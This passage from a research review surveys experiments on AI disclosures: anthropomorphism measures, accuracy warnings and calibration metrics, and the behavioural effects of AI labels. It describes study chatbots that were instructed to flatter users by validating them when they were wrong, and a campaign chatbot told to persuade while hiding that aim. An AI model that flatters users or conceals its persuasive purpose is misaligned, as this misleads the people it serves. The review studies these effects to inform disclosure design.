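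All four systems had similar profiles, with frequent relationship-building and use of "I". The behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the conversations that contained the behaviour first showed it after the first reply. A test that asks a model a single question, as Gausen and colleagues' identity test did, would miss those cases.

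The researchers then tested whether their scores were related to what people think of the AI. They instructed one model to show either many or few of the behaviours, and 1,101 people each talked to one of the two versions for 10 to 20 minutes. On four Godspeed anthropomorphism questions, the version with many behaviours averaged 4 out of 5 and the version with few averaged 3.25. A random user of the first version would give a higher score than a random user of the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

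That supports using text scores to compare very different chatbots. But the two versions differed in many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which of them affected people, and Godspeed mainly measures how natural a system seems. So the text scores may predict perceived human-likeness better than they predict belief in a mind.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had participants describe the chatbot in a short paragraph, then scored the paragraphs with a program called AnthroScore. The program hides each mention of the chatbot and uses a language model to estimate whether a human pronoun or "it" would fit the gap better. In the typical description, a human pronoun was four times as likely as a non-human one for the version with many humanlike behaviours, and three times as likely for the version with few. The method can detect when people describe a chatbot as a person, without asking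 them whether it is one. However, the high score for the version with few humanlike behaviours suggests that the method also reflects ordinary ways of talking about anything that holds a conversation.

In experiments where the model words the disclosure itself, text scoring can also show whether the rest of its conversation became stiffer.

### Choosing an instrument

A study of what an AI discloses about its capacities should normally ask users directly about the belief the disclosure is meant to change, and include a few items on related capacities from a mind inventory. The other instruments measure different things.

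| What the researcher wants to know | Instrument | Scoring | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether users hold the target belief | One proposition, with follow-up questions about what it implies | Probability from 0 to 100% | Participants repeat the disclosure |
| Which mental capacities users attribute to the AI | Mind-perception inventory | Average for each group of capacities, and for each capacity the disclosure names | Figurative answers; ratings already near the bottom |
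| Whether one version seems more human than another | Godspeed anthropomorphism items, without the one about movement | Average from 1 to 5 | Tracks naturalness and friendliness more than belief in a mind |
| Whether some people are more inclined to see minds in things | IDAQ, before the disclosure | Total from 0 to 150 | Misuse as a measure of whether the disclosure worked |
| What gives users a human impression | Open question, with at least two coders | Share of users who mention each cue | Confusing what users notice with what they conclude |
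| Whether users describe the AI as a person unprompted | AnthroScore on their written descriptions | Likelihood of human pronouns relative to non-human ones | Picks up ordinary figures of speech |
| How humanlike the AI's own language is | Multi-turn scoring of its replies | Share of replies that show each behaviour | Does not measure anyone's beliefs |

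## Testing disclosures about accuracy and uncertainty

Reliability disclosures allow the strictest test of any self-disclosure, because researchers can score what users believe about each separate answer. If a user thinks her chatbot's answers about medicines are nearly always right, a pharmacist can check a hundred of them, but nobody can disprove her belief that it gets lonely. Researchers usually show participants a question and the AI's answer, then ask how likely the answer is to be right, from 0 to 100%. They repeat this with a few dozen answers, some right and some wrong, and show the disclosure to a random half of the participants.

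### Calibration gap and discrimination

The calibration gap is users' average confidence in the answers minus the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how much more confident users are in right answers than in wrong ones. A disclosure can narrow the calibration gap without improving discrimination, or the reverse.

Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right, and users who see no warning are 85% confident in its answers on average. When the company adds the line "AI can make mistakes", users' confidence falls by 11 points on every answer, right or wrong. In another version, the assistant warns users only about answers it probably got wrong.

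| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Average | Calibration gap | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 88% | 78% | 85% | 15 points | 10 points |
| General warning | 77% | 67% | 74% | 4 points | 10 points |
| Warning on doubtful answers | 80% | 60% | 74% | 4 points | 20 points |

The company could fairly report that the general warning closes most of the calibration gap, but users are no better at spotting the 30 errors. Users who have become more doubtful have more reason to look up a dose before taking it, but the warning doesn't help them decide which doses to look up.

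Researchers who want a single number can square the error score for single propositions and average the squares over all the answers. If every user gave exactly the figures in the table, the result would be 0.19 without a warning, 0.17 with the general warning and 0.14 with the specific one, where 0 is perfect. The general warning improves this result only by reducing the calibration gap, so it is better to report the two quantities separately as well.

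The calibration gap can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose users are 90% confident in half of the answers, of which 75% are right, and 50% confident in the other half, of which 65% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, although users are overconfident by 15 points on the first half and underconfident by 15 points on the second. To measure such errors, researchers can use the expected calibration error. They sort the ratings into bands by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. In this example, the expected calibration error is 15 points.

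The common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a user rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Subtracting 11 points from every rating doesn't change the AUC.

The calibration gap depends heavily on which questions the researcher picks. A study needs plenty of wrong answers to measure discrimination, so it may include far more of them than people see in ordinary use. Participants with sensible expectations will then look overconfident. Comparing two groups that rate the same answers is still fair, but the gap itself is weak evidence about users outside the study.

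### What people can tell from the answer itself

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both calibration and discrimination. They had 301 people in the United States judge 40 answers each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. For each answer, the researchers also calculated the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer being right, but they never showed participants this number.

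Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' own confidence did so with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the information in the models' confidence about which answers were doubtful.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had picked questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The selection probably helped the models' AUC too, since it guaranteed a supply of answers that they were clearly unsure of. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" in another sense, for the difference between how well people and models are calibrated.)

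In a second experiment, answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence closely matched the wording. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A disclosure that makes an answer longer could therefore raise users' confidence regardless of its content.

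The researchers had assigned these openings without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate what honest wording would achieve, they kept only the ratings where the opening happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. Both calibration and discrimination were better in this subset than with ordinary explanations. But nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording was consistently informative. People who used one might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or might stop noticing it after a week.

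Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants were supposed to rely on their own knowledge and the model's response, and most had no special knowledge of the subjects. Someone with a reference book might have done better, so researchers testing a reliability disclosure should decide in advance whether participants can look things up.

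### General notices

In a German experiment from October 2023, 508 adults read a conversation in which a fictitious chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half first saw a general disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Trustworthiness ratings fell by an estimated d of about 0.14, and credibility ratings by about 0.13. By a rough calculation, the 90% confidence intervals stop just short of 0.3, the smallest effect of interest the researchers had set in advance. The study therefore rules out a moderate effect on these two ratings, but not an effect of 0.2. The disclaimer did significantly lower ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, by about 0.2, which is also below the 0.3 threshold.

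Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's sources. Excluding them did not change the results, so inattention is probably not the whole explanation.

A larger problem for our purposes is that everything in the conversation was true. If the disclaimer had made people doubt what was said, their beliefs about nanoparticles would have become less accurate. The experiment also could not measure discrimination between right and wrong answers, because there were no wrong answers. It does show that a vague notice hardly changes people's opinion of a chatbot.

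*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to reach diagnoses. The familiar warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they took its advice, compared with no warning. Of the remedies reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Blanchard and colleagues also note that most studies record only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted or checked it. A student who doubts a diagnosis but has no better idea may still go along with it, and such a study would count the warning as a failure.

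Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answer. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong about half the time. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

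| When the advice differed from their first answer | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder | 71% | 44% |

The reminder was identical on right and wrong advice, so any improvement in telling them apart had to come from what people did after reading it. A logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, and the reminder may have prompted some people to reread the question. When the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs, where many of the beans are hidden, the reminder did not significantly improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. The evidence for the logic result is only modest (p = 0.04, and one of several comparisons), so the test needs repeating.

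*Chat but Verify*, an experiment by Liao and Sundar, also suggests that checking a reply matters more than seeing a notice. In it, 477 people consulted a health chatbot that gave them misinformation. Those who used a chattier version trusted it more. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, another had to click a button to verify the reply, a third could click the button if they wished, and a fourth had neither.

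*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which every chatbot reply was false, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half did so when clicking was optional. This difference may be partly because warier people chose to click. Without true replies for comparison, the study also can't show whether the button made people better at judging claims or only more suspicious, though a button that leads to real evidence should support true claims too.

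A notice that lowers everyone's trust equally will help when the AI is wrong and do harm when it is right, so its net effect depends on how often the AI errs. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trusting the chatbot helped participants find the correct answer when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. A notice could even raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) quotes a participant who felt more confident because a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The study had 52 participants, so this is only a possibility to test for.

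### Warnings attached to particular answers

A warning on a particular answer can directly improve users' discrimination between right and wrong answers, if they respond to it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics exercise or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong plant advice, for instance, was to water it every day and keep it in direct sunlight.

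Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence. The sign was a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer accompanied by sources. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

The average was 3.77 with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. By coincidence, the averages were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. Both differences are small (d < 0.2).

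Warren and colleagues assigned the signs without regard to whether the answer was right, so the signs could not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. But the two effects did not interact, so we can estimate the effect of a perfect sign, one that showed high confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one. If people responded to it as weakly as they did here, the difference between right and wrong answers would double to about 0.3 points, and AUC would rise from roughly 0.55 to 0.59, which is still not much better than guessing.

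This is probably too pessimistic, because each participant saw only one answer with one sign and had nothing to compare it with, a limitation that Warren and colleagues acknowledge. Steyvers and colleagues showed each person 40 answers with varied wording, and their confidence in the answers followed the wording closely. Real users also see many answers, but they aren't asked to rate each one. The most informative study would give every participant a series of answers with signs that track accuracy, and a task other than judging the answers.

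People may also misunderstand what a confidence rating means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had "double-checked", so she would not need to. Researchers can test for such misunderstandings with a transfer question, such as "Out of 100 answers marked 85%, about how many are right?"

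Marking individual words has had discouraging results, though it seems more precise. Bo and colleagues highlighted the words that GPT-4o had given low probability. On the logic questions, people switched to wrong advice less often with highlighting than without it (38% against 56%), but they also seemed to switch to right advice less often (52% against 66%, a difference that could be chance). A word may have low probability because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, which has no bearing on whether the sentence is true.

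*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on where to display uncertainty in an AI's answers. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marks on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. These people apparently used the AI's account of its own uncertainty in place of outside evidence.

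### How good a specific warning can be

A warning about a specific answer can't be more reliable than the confidence signal it is based on. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to estimate its average error rate from its ability to identify which of its answers are wrong. It cites a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which a confidence signal separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

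For the assistant that gets 70 of 100 answers right, a value of 0.79 means that if the company sets the threshold so that the warning appears on 21 of the 30 wrong answers, it will also appear on about 19 of the 70 right ones. This assumes that the signal's scores follow normal curves with equal spread for right and wrong answers.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a warning | 21 | 19 | 53% |
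| Answers without a warning | 9 | 51 | 15% |

The warning is useful because users can find most of the errors by checking only the 40 marked answers instead of all 100. But nearly half of the warnings are false alarms, and a user who trusts every unmarked answer will be wrong about one time in seven.

False alarms make up a larger share of warnings as models improve. If the assistant got 95 of 100 answers right and the signal were equally good, only about one marked answer in eight would be wrong. Users might reasonably start to ignore the warnings, so a company should retest them whenever it changes the model.

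The unmarked errors matter more when the AI words them confidently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. To calculate the resulting risk, the study multiplied two rates:

overreliance risk = rate of reliance on confident wording × rate at which confident wording is wrong

The risk averaged nearly 10% across languages for GPT-4o and was about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. A notice can reduce this risk only by changing how users respond to the model's answers. Developers can also reduce it by training the model to sound confident less often when it is wrong, which would help even users who never read a notice.

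### Choosing between general and specific warnings

General warnings suit users who greatly overestimate an AI overall, such as people new to it. At best, these warnings bring users' average confidence closer to the AI's average accuracy. A figure such as "about 7 in 10 answers on this subject are right" gives users a target for their confidence, which "can make mistakes" does not. General warnings can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check, so they will do little for users who can't check. Answer-specific warnings can help users tell the difference even without checking, but they depend on a good signal of accuracy and on users who understand it.

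A warning can also cover one kind of question. "I often get drug doses for children wrong" tells a parent which answers to check. The company can write this warning from a set of graded answers, without a reliable signal of whether each reply is correct. Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for such warnings promising but limited. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in three domains, where descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately.

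Warnings about an AI's accuracy would be less necessary if users could work out for themselves how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by having people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes per question. On the first four questions, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always argued for a wrong one.

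When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% for the accurate adviser and 48% for the inaccurate one, and the researchers found no advantage for the accurate adviser. People evidently could not tell from the conversations alone that an adviser was always wrong.

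Outside a laboratory, few users learn the right answer immediately after each conversation. A disclosure could provide some of this information by stating the adviser's record, for example "this assistant was wrong on all four questions you have discussed". Researchers could add a group that sees this statement but no correct answers, and measure how much of the 46-point difference between the two advisers the statement restores.

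## Testing whether a disclosure changes what people do

A user can answer every question about a disclosure correctly and still behave as if she had never read it. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon documented something similar with desktop computers. *Are people polite to computers?* describes experiments in which 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance. They entered their ratings on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it more highly, much as people give a teacher kinder feedback to her face. Another 30 people did the same with a voice-based computer.

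Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of studies and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people also favoured computers on their own team and had gendered expectations of them, even when they explicitly denied that computers should be treated socially.

The politeness experiments had only about ten people per group. By Lehr's rule, groups that small give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large (d of about 1.3), so I would not treat the politeness effect as settled. The machines were also far simpler than today's chatbots. But if people can respond socially to a machine while denying that they do, a disclosure could appear to succeed on a questionnaire when it had changed only people's answers. It also seems unwise to let a chatbot ask users what they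 think of it.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to belief. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) notes that Nass and Moon distinguished mindless social responses from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a deliberate belief that the machine has human characteristics. Someone who thanks a chatbot may know that it is a machine. Social responses to people and machines also differ. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people showed more interpersonal displays when they were told that the same interviewer was human rather than a machine. Researchers therefore need to measure both beliefs and behaviour.

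### Behaviours worth recording

Influence is the change an AI causes in users' opinions, decisions or actions, as distinct from what they think of the AI. Five measures of influence are practical for most chatbots.

| Behaviour | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | How often users switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | Switching is good when the AI is right |
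| Opinions moved | The same rating before and after a conversation | People may hide a change once they know the AI's purpose |
| Personal matters confided | Number and sensitivity of personal details in the transcript | Some people confide more because no human is listening |
| Money spent | Purchases, subscriptions, or sums sent in a game with real stakes | Laboratory stakes are small |
| Return visits | Logged sessions over the following weeks | People also return from habit, or because they need the product |

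The researcher should decide beforehand whether more or less of a behavior counts as an improvement. This is hardest to decide when the behavior is confiding in the AI. If users confide more after an identity disclosure because they feel less judged, the disclosure may have worked as intended, unless they also wrongly think that nobody can read what they type.

Stated intentions are easier to collect than data on actions, but the two can show different effects. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. A researcher who measured only intentions might have concluded that knowing the source was an AI protected people from its influence.

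The two main label experiments of 2026 measured opinions and intentions. Neither recorded spending or actual return visits.

### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, such as a time they had excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. It replied eight times. One group saw no label, and each of the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

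- **Identity:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery warning:** the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Flattery and harm warning:** the same text, with a statement that such behaviour has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and answered three questions about making amends, such as whether they should apologise.

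| Difference from no label (d) | Identity | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Not detectable | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Stated likelihood of returning | Not detectable | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
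| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The identity banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both flattery warnings made people somewhat more critical of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how they saw their own conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between perception and influence.

The evidence for that gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With the longer warning, trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right fell by 0.09. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the estimates are almost the same size. The gap is clearer for making amends, where the estimates are close to zero.

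The study also did not show that the warnings had no meaningful effect on people's belief that they were right. The 95% confidence intervals for the two warnings extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, past the preregistered limit of 0.15. The slightly narrower 90% intervals normally used in equivalence tests would also cross the limit. For making amends, the study ruled out an improvement of 0.15 from the longer warning, but not from the shorter one.

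Every group talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how much the flattery influenced people. A reduction of 0.09 would remove nearly all of the harm if flattery had raised people's belief that they were right by 0.1, but less than a quarter of it if flattery had raised that belief by 0.4. Earlier experiments had found that flattering AI makes people less willing to repair conflicts than a non-flattering version does, but a fifth group using a non-flattering chatbot would have let the researchers estimate what share of the influence each warning removed.

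### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much their chatbot changed people's views of a policy. In a conversation presented as outreach from a campaign, the chatbot used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 British policies. The 1,500 participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after two to six rounds of chat.

| What participants saw | Average movement towards the chatbot's position |
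|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and purpose disclosure | 6.3 points |

After adjustment for starting opinions, the AI label changed how far people's opinions moved by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). The interval is well within the researchers' limit of 3.7 points in either direction, so the label made no meaningful difference to persuasion in this study.

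The label had little chance of informing anyone, since nearly everyone in the unlabelled group already knew that they were talking to an AI.

The purpose disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal and instructions, including an order not to tell users that it was trying to persuade them. This reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect against the unlabelled group was in the same direction for all 60 policies, but the method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, so the true effects may vary more than the estimates do.

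Participants who had just read that a chatbot was trying to change their minds may have been reluctant to admit that it had succeeded, but their behaviour in the chat suggests that this reluctance isn't the whole explanation. In the purpose group, 15.5% wrote a phrase of disagreement, such as "I doubt" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the unlabelled group and 7.5% of the label group. The purpose group also reported more counterarguing and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, though not significantly more infuriating. A later survey that seemed unrelated to the study would be a better check for reluctance.

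People in the purpose group wrote slightly more messages than those in the unlabelled group (3.4 against 3.0), so they didn't simply leave sooner. But everyone had to complete two rounds, whereas a voter who receives such a message at home can close it. The experiment could therefore have missed an important effect of disclosing the purpose, which is that some people would never start the conversation.

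The disclosure also made people see the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties for organisations that use them. Companies and campaigns therefore have a reason to prefer the AI label, which satisfies the identity rule and barely makes them less persuasive.

### Other experiments on AI labels

The label's failure matches most earlier research. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. An AI had written all the arguments, but the researchers attributed them to an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or named no author.

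The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), and it didn't significantly change people's judgements of accuracy or their intentions to share the message. Unlike the chatbot users, many of these readers learned something from the label. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, while about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI, so a label without it could have a different effect.

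In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups. The comparison is weaker because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly referred to their partner as human in their comments, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding people who had detected the AI did not change the result.

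*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points among people who thought they were debating a human, but by 7 among people who knew it was an AI. The researchers had expected the AI to be more persuasive, but participants found it less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

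Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and these may have been harder to persuade. By a rough calculation, if none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average fall in the human group would have been about 9 points, still slightly more than 7. The study also compared labeling the AI as an AI with falsely saying it was human, so the result is relevant to a bot that people would otherwise take for a person, but not to an app whose users all know it is an AI. Health may be different from other subjects, or people may have become warier of AI since Boissin and colleagues collected their data.

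Labels on pictures have a clearer effect. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and stated willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. A photograph is evidence that something happened because a camera was there, so learning that an AI made the image removes that evidence. The quality of a written argument about college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

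### Why purpose disclosure worked better than the flattery warning

A lack of new information is a better explanation for the AI label's failure than for the flattery warning's. People already knew what the label disclosed, whereas the purpose disclosure gave them new information. The flattery warning also seems to have given people new information, since they found the chatbot less objective after reading it. That information was relevant, because praise from a chatbot that praises everybody is no evidence that you behaved well.

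The flattery warning was much vaguer than the purpose disclosure, though. It stated that the chatbot "may" agree with users who are wrong, so users had to work out whether this was happening to them. The purpose disclosure stated that the chatbot had been told to argue for a particular position, which users could then watch it do.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide some evidence in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that specific warnings have more effect than general ones. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to correct it. A warning that the model was biased against the participant's own party reduced the correction's effect by 23%, and a stronger version with details about OpenAI's chief executive reduced it by 28%.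 Both warnings had significantly more effect than a general caution that AI systems can be biased. But besides being more detailed than the caution, they presented the chatbot as a political opponent.

The closest equivalent for flattery would be a card that read "This chatbot has been instructed to take your side, whatever you did", followed by the instructions. Participants would have to look at it for ten seconds, as they did with the purpose disclosure. Prominence alone can't explain the difference between the two experiments, because the AI label was on an equally prominent card and had no effect. But a useful message may still need to be prominent to work.

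**Beliefs about oneself.** Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people find flattery harder to discount than a false claim about the world, because flattery concerns their view of themselves. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they have been flattered. This seems plausible to me, but it can't be the full explanation, because Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that flattering AI produced in political discussions.

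The campaign chatbot also often argued against what people already thought, so they could resist it by keeping their opinion, whereas resisting the flattering chatbot meant giving up a comfortable opinion. If this difference mattered, the purpose disclosure should have provoked less resistance among people who already supported the policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant sign of this in anger or counterarguing, but they didn't report the corresponding test for persuasion.

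The warnings in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment left one set of ratings unchanged, those of how far the chatbot made people feel understood, validated and cared for. If these feelings produce the influence, a warning aimed at people's judgement won't address it. The researchers also cite earlier work on human flattery, in which praise affected people's behaviour even though they recognised it as insincere. The campaign chatbot, by contrast, relied on facts, which people can dispute.

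The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because nobody varied how caring the chatbot was. A researcher could have the chatbot side with the user warmly or dryly, with and without a warning. If the warning worked only when the chatbot was dry, the emotional explanation would look much stronger.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr averaged three opinion ratings and adjusted for the same ratings taken beforehand. Ibrahim and colleagues used one question, asked only afterwards, to measure people's belief that they were right, so random variation could more easily hide an effect in their study.

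The estimates also differ. The purpose disclosure had a d of 0.25, while the longer flattery warning had a d of 0.09 on people's belief that they were right. If we treat the two scales as comparable, which is generous, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the campaign chatbot moved opinions by about 0.47 standard deviations without a disclosure, so the purpose disclosure removed about half of its influence. If flattery shifted people's belief by only 0.18, the warning's reduction of 0.09 would also be half, and the two disclosures would have been equally effective in proportion to the influence they countered.

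I suspect the warning's vagueness explains more of the difference than the subject does, but the evidence doesn't settle it. An experiment could separate the two by giving people either a vague warning or a full disclosure of the chatbot's purpose, in either a policy discussion or a personal conflict. It would need about 1,200 people in each of the four groups to detect a difference of 0.16 between the subjects in the advantage of full disclosure. Adding a group with no warning and a group with a neutral chatbot for each subject would show how much influence a disclosure could remove.

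### Whether beliefs about the AI's mind predict taking its advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found little support, at least for factual advice, for one way that capacity disclosures are sometimes supposed to protect people. The idea is that a user who learns that the chatbot has no feelings will trust it less, and then rely on it less.

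In one study, 410 American adults each answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After every answer, participants saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their minds. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, and about 62% of it was right. It disagreed with the participant's first answer 39% of the time, and participants switched in 58% of those cases. They also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental capacities, ten related to intelligence and ten to experience, such as happiness and fear.

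| Rating of ChatGPT | Relationship with following its advice |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Clearly positive |
| Experience | Weakly negative |
| Consciousness | Weakly negative (r = −0.10), with strong evidence against a positive relationship |

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported trusting its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they didn't follow it more often. A researcher who had measured only reported trust would have drawn the wrong conclusion about behaviour.

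These are correlations, and people may call ChatGPT intelligent because they already rely on it. Still, they are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the companion video raised mind attribution without significantly changing reliance. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on chatbots and mental health, also says there is limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more open to belief shifts.

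For factual advice, a disclosure about errors is therefore more likely to change behaviour than one about feelings. Advice about a marriage may be different, since a user might follow it because she thinks the chatbot cares about her. Colombatto and colleagues raise this possibility. Researchers could test it with the same design, using personal dilemmas instead of the country questions and randomly assigning a capacity disclosure instead of relying on a correlation.

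### When unchanged behaviour is reasonable

A chatbot's disclosure that it is an AI hasn't necessarily failed if a user understands it and is persuaded by the chatbot anyway. If the chatbot cites a true and relevant fact about housing costs, she has a good reason to change her mind about housing policy, whoever cited it. An identity disclosure should change her behaviour only if she was relying on the speaker being human, for example by trusting its claim to have lived in the area.

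Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose gives a user more reason to hold back, because a campaigner can select true facts or invent false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from earlier experiments, in which a fact-check rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under others. But even a fully informed user might reasonably change her view somewhat. The 6.3-point effect that remained after disclosure could therefore reflect manipulation, a fair response to good arguments, or both.

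Changed behaviour isn't always a success either. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning contained only factual statements and made people resist the chatbot, but the chatbot was defending the consensus among economists. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% with one. A regulator who counted resistance as protection would mistake this for an improvement.

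One solution is to include both good and bad advice, and to ask whether the disclosure reduces the influence of the bad advice more than that of the good:

selective resistance = fall in influence of bad advice − fall in influence of good advice

On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, the reminder to verify lowered switching to wrong advice by 12 percentage points and raised switching to right advice by 5. Selective resistance, the drop in switching to wrong advice minus the drop in switching to right advice, was therefore 17 points. A notice that reduced both kinds of switching equally would score zero. For political opinions, where there may be no right answer, researchers could instead vary whether the chatbot's supporting facts are true.

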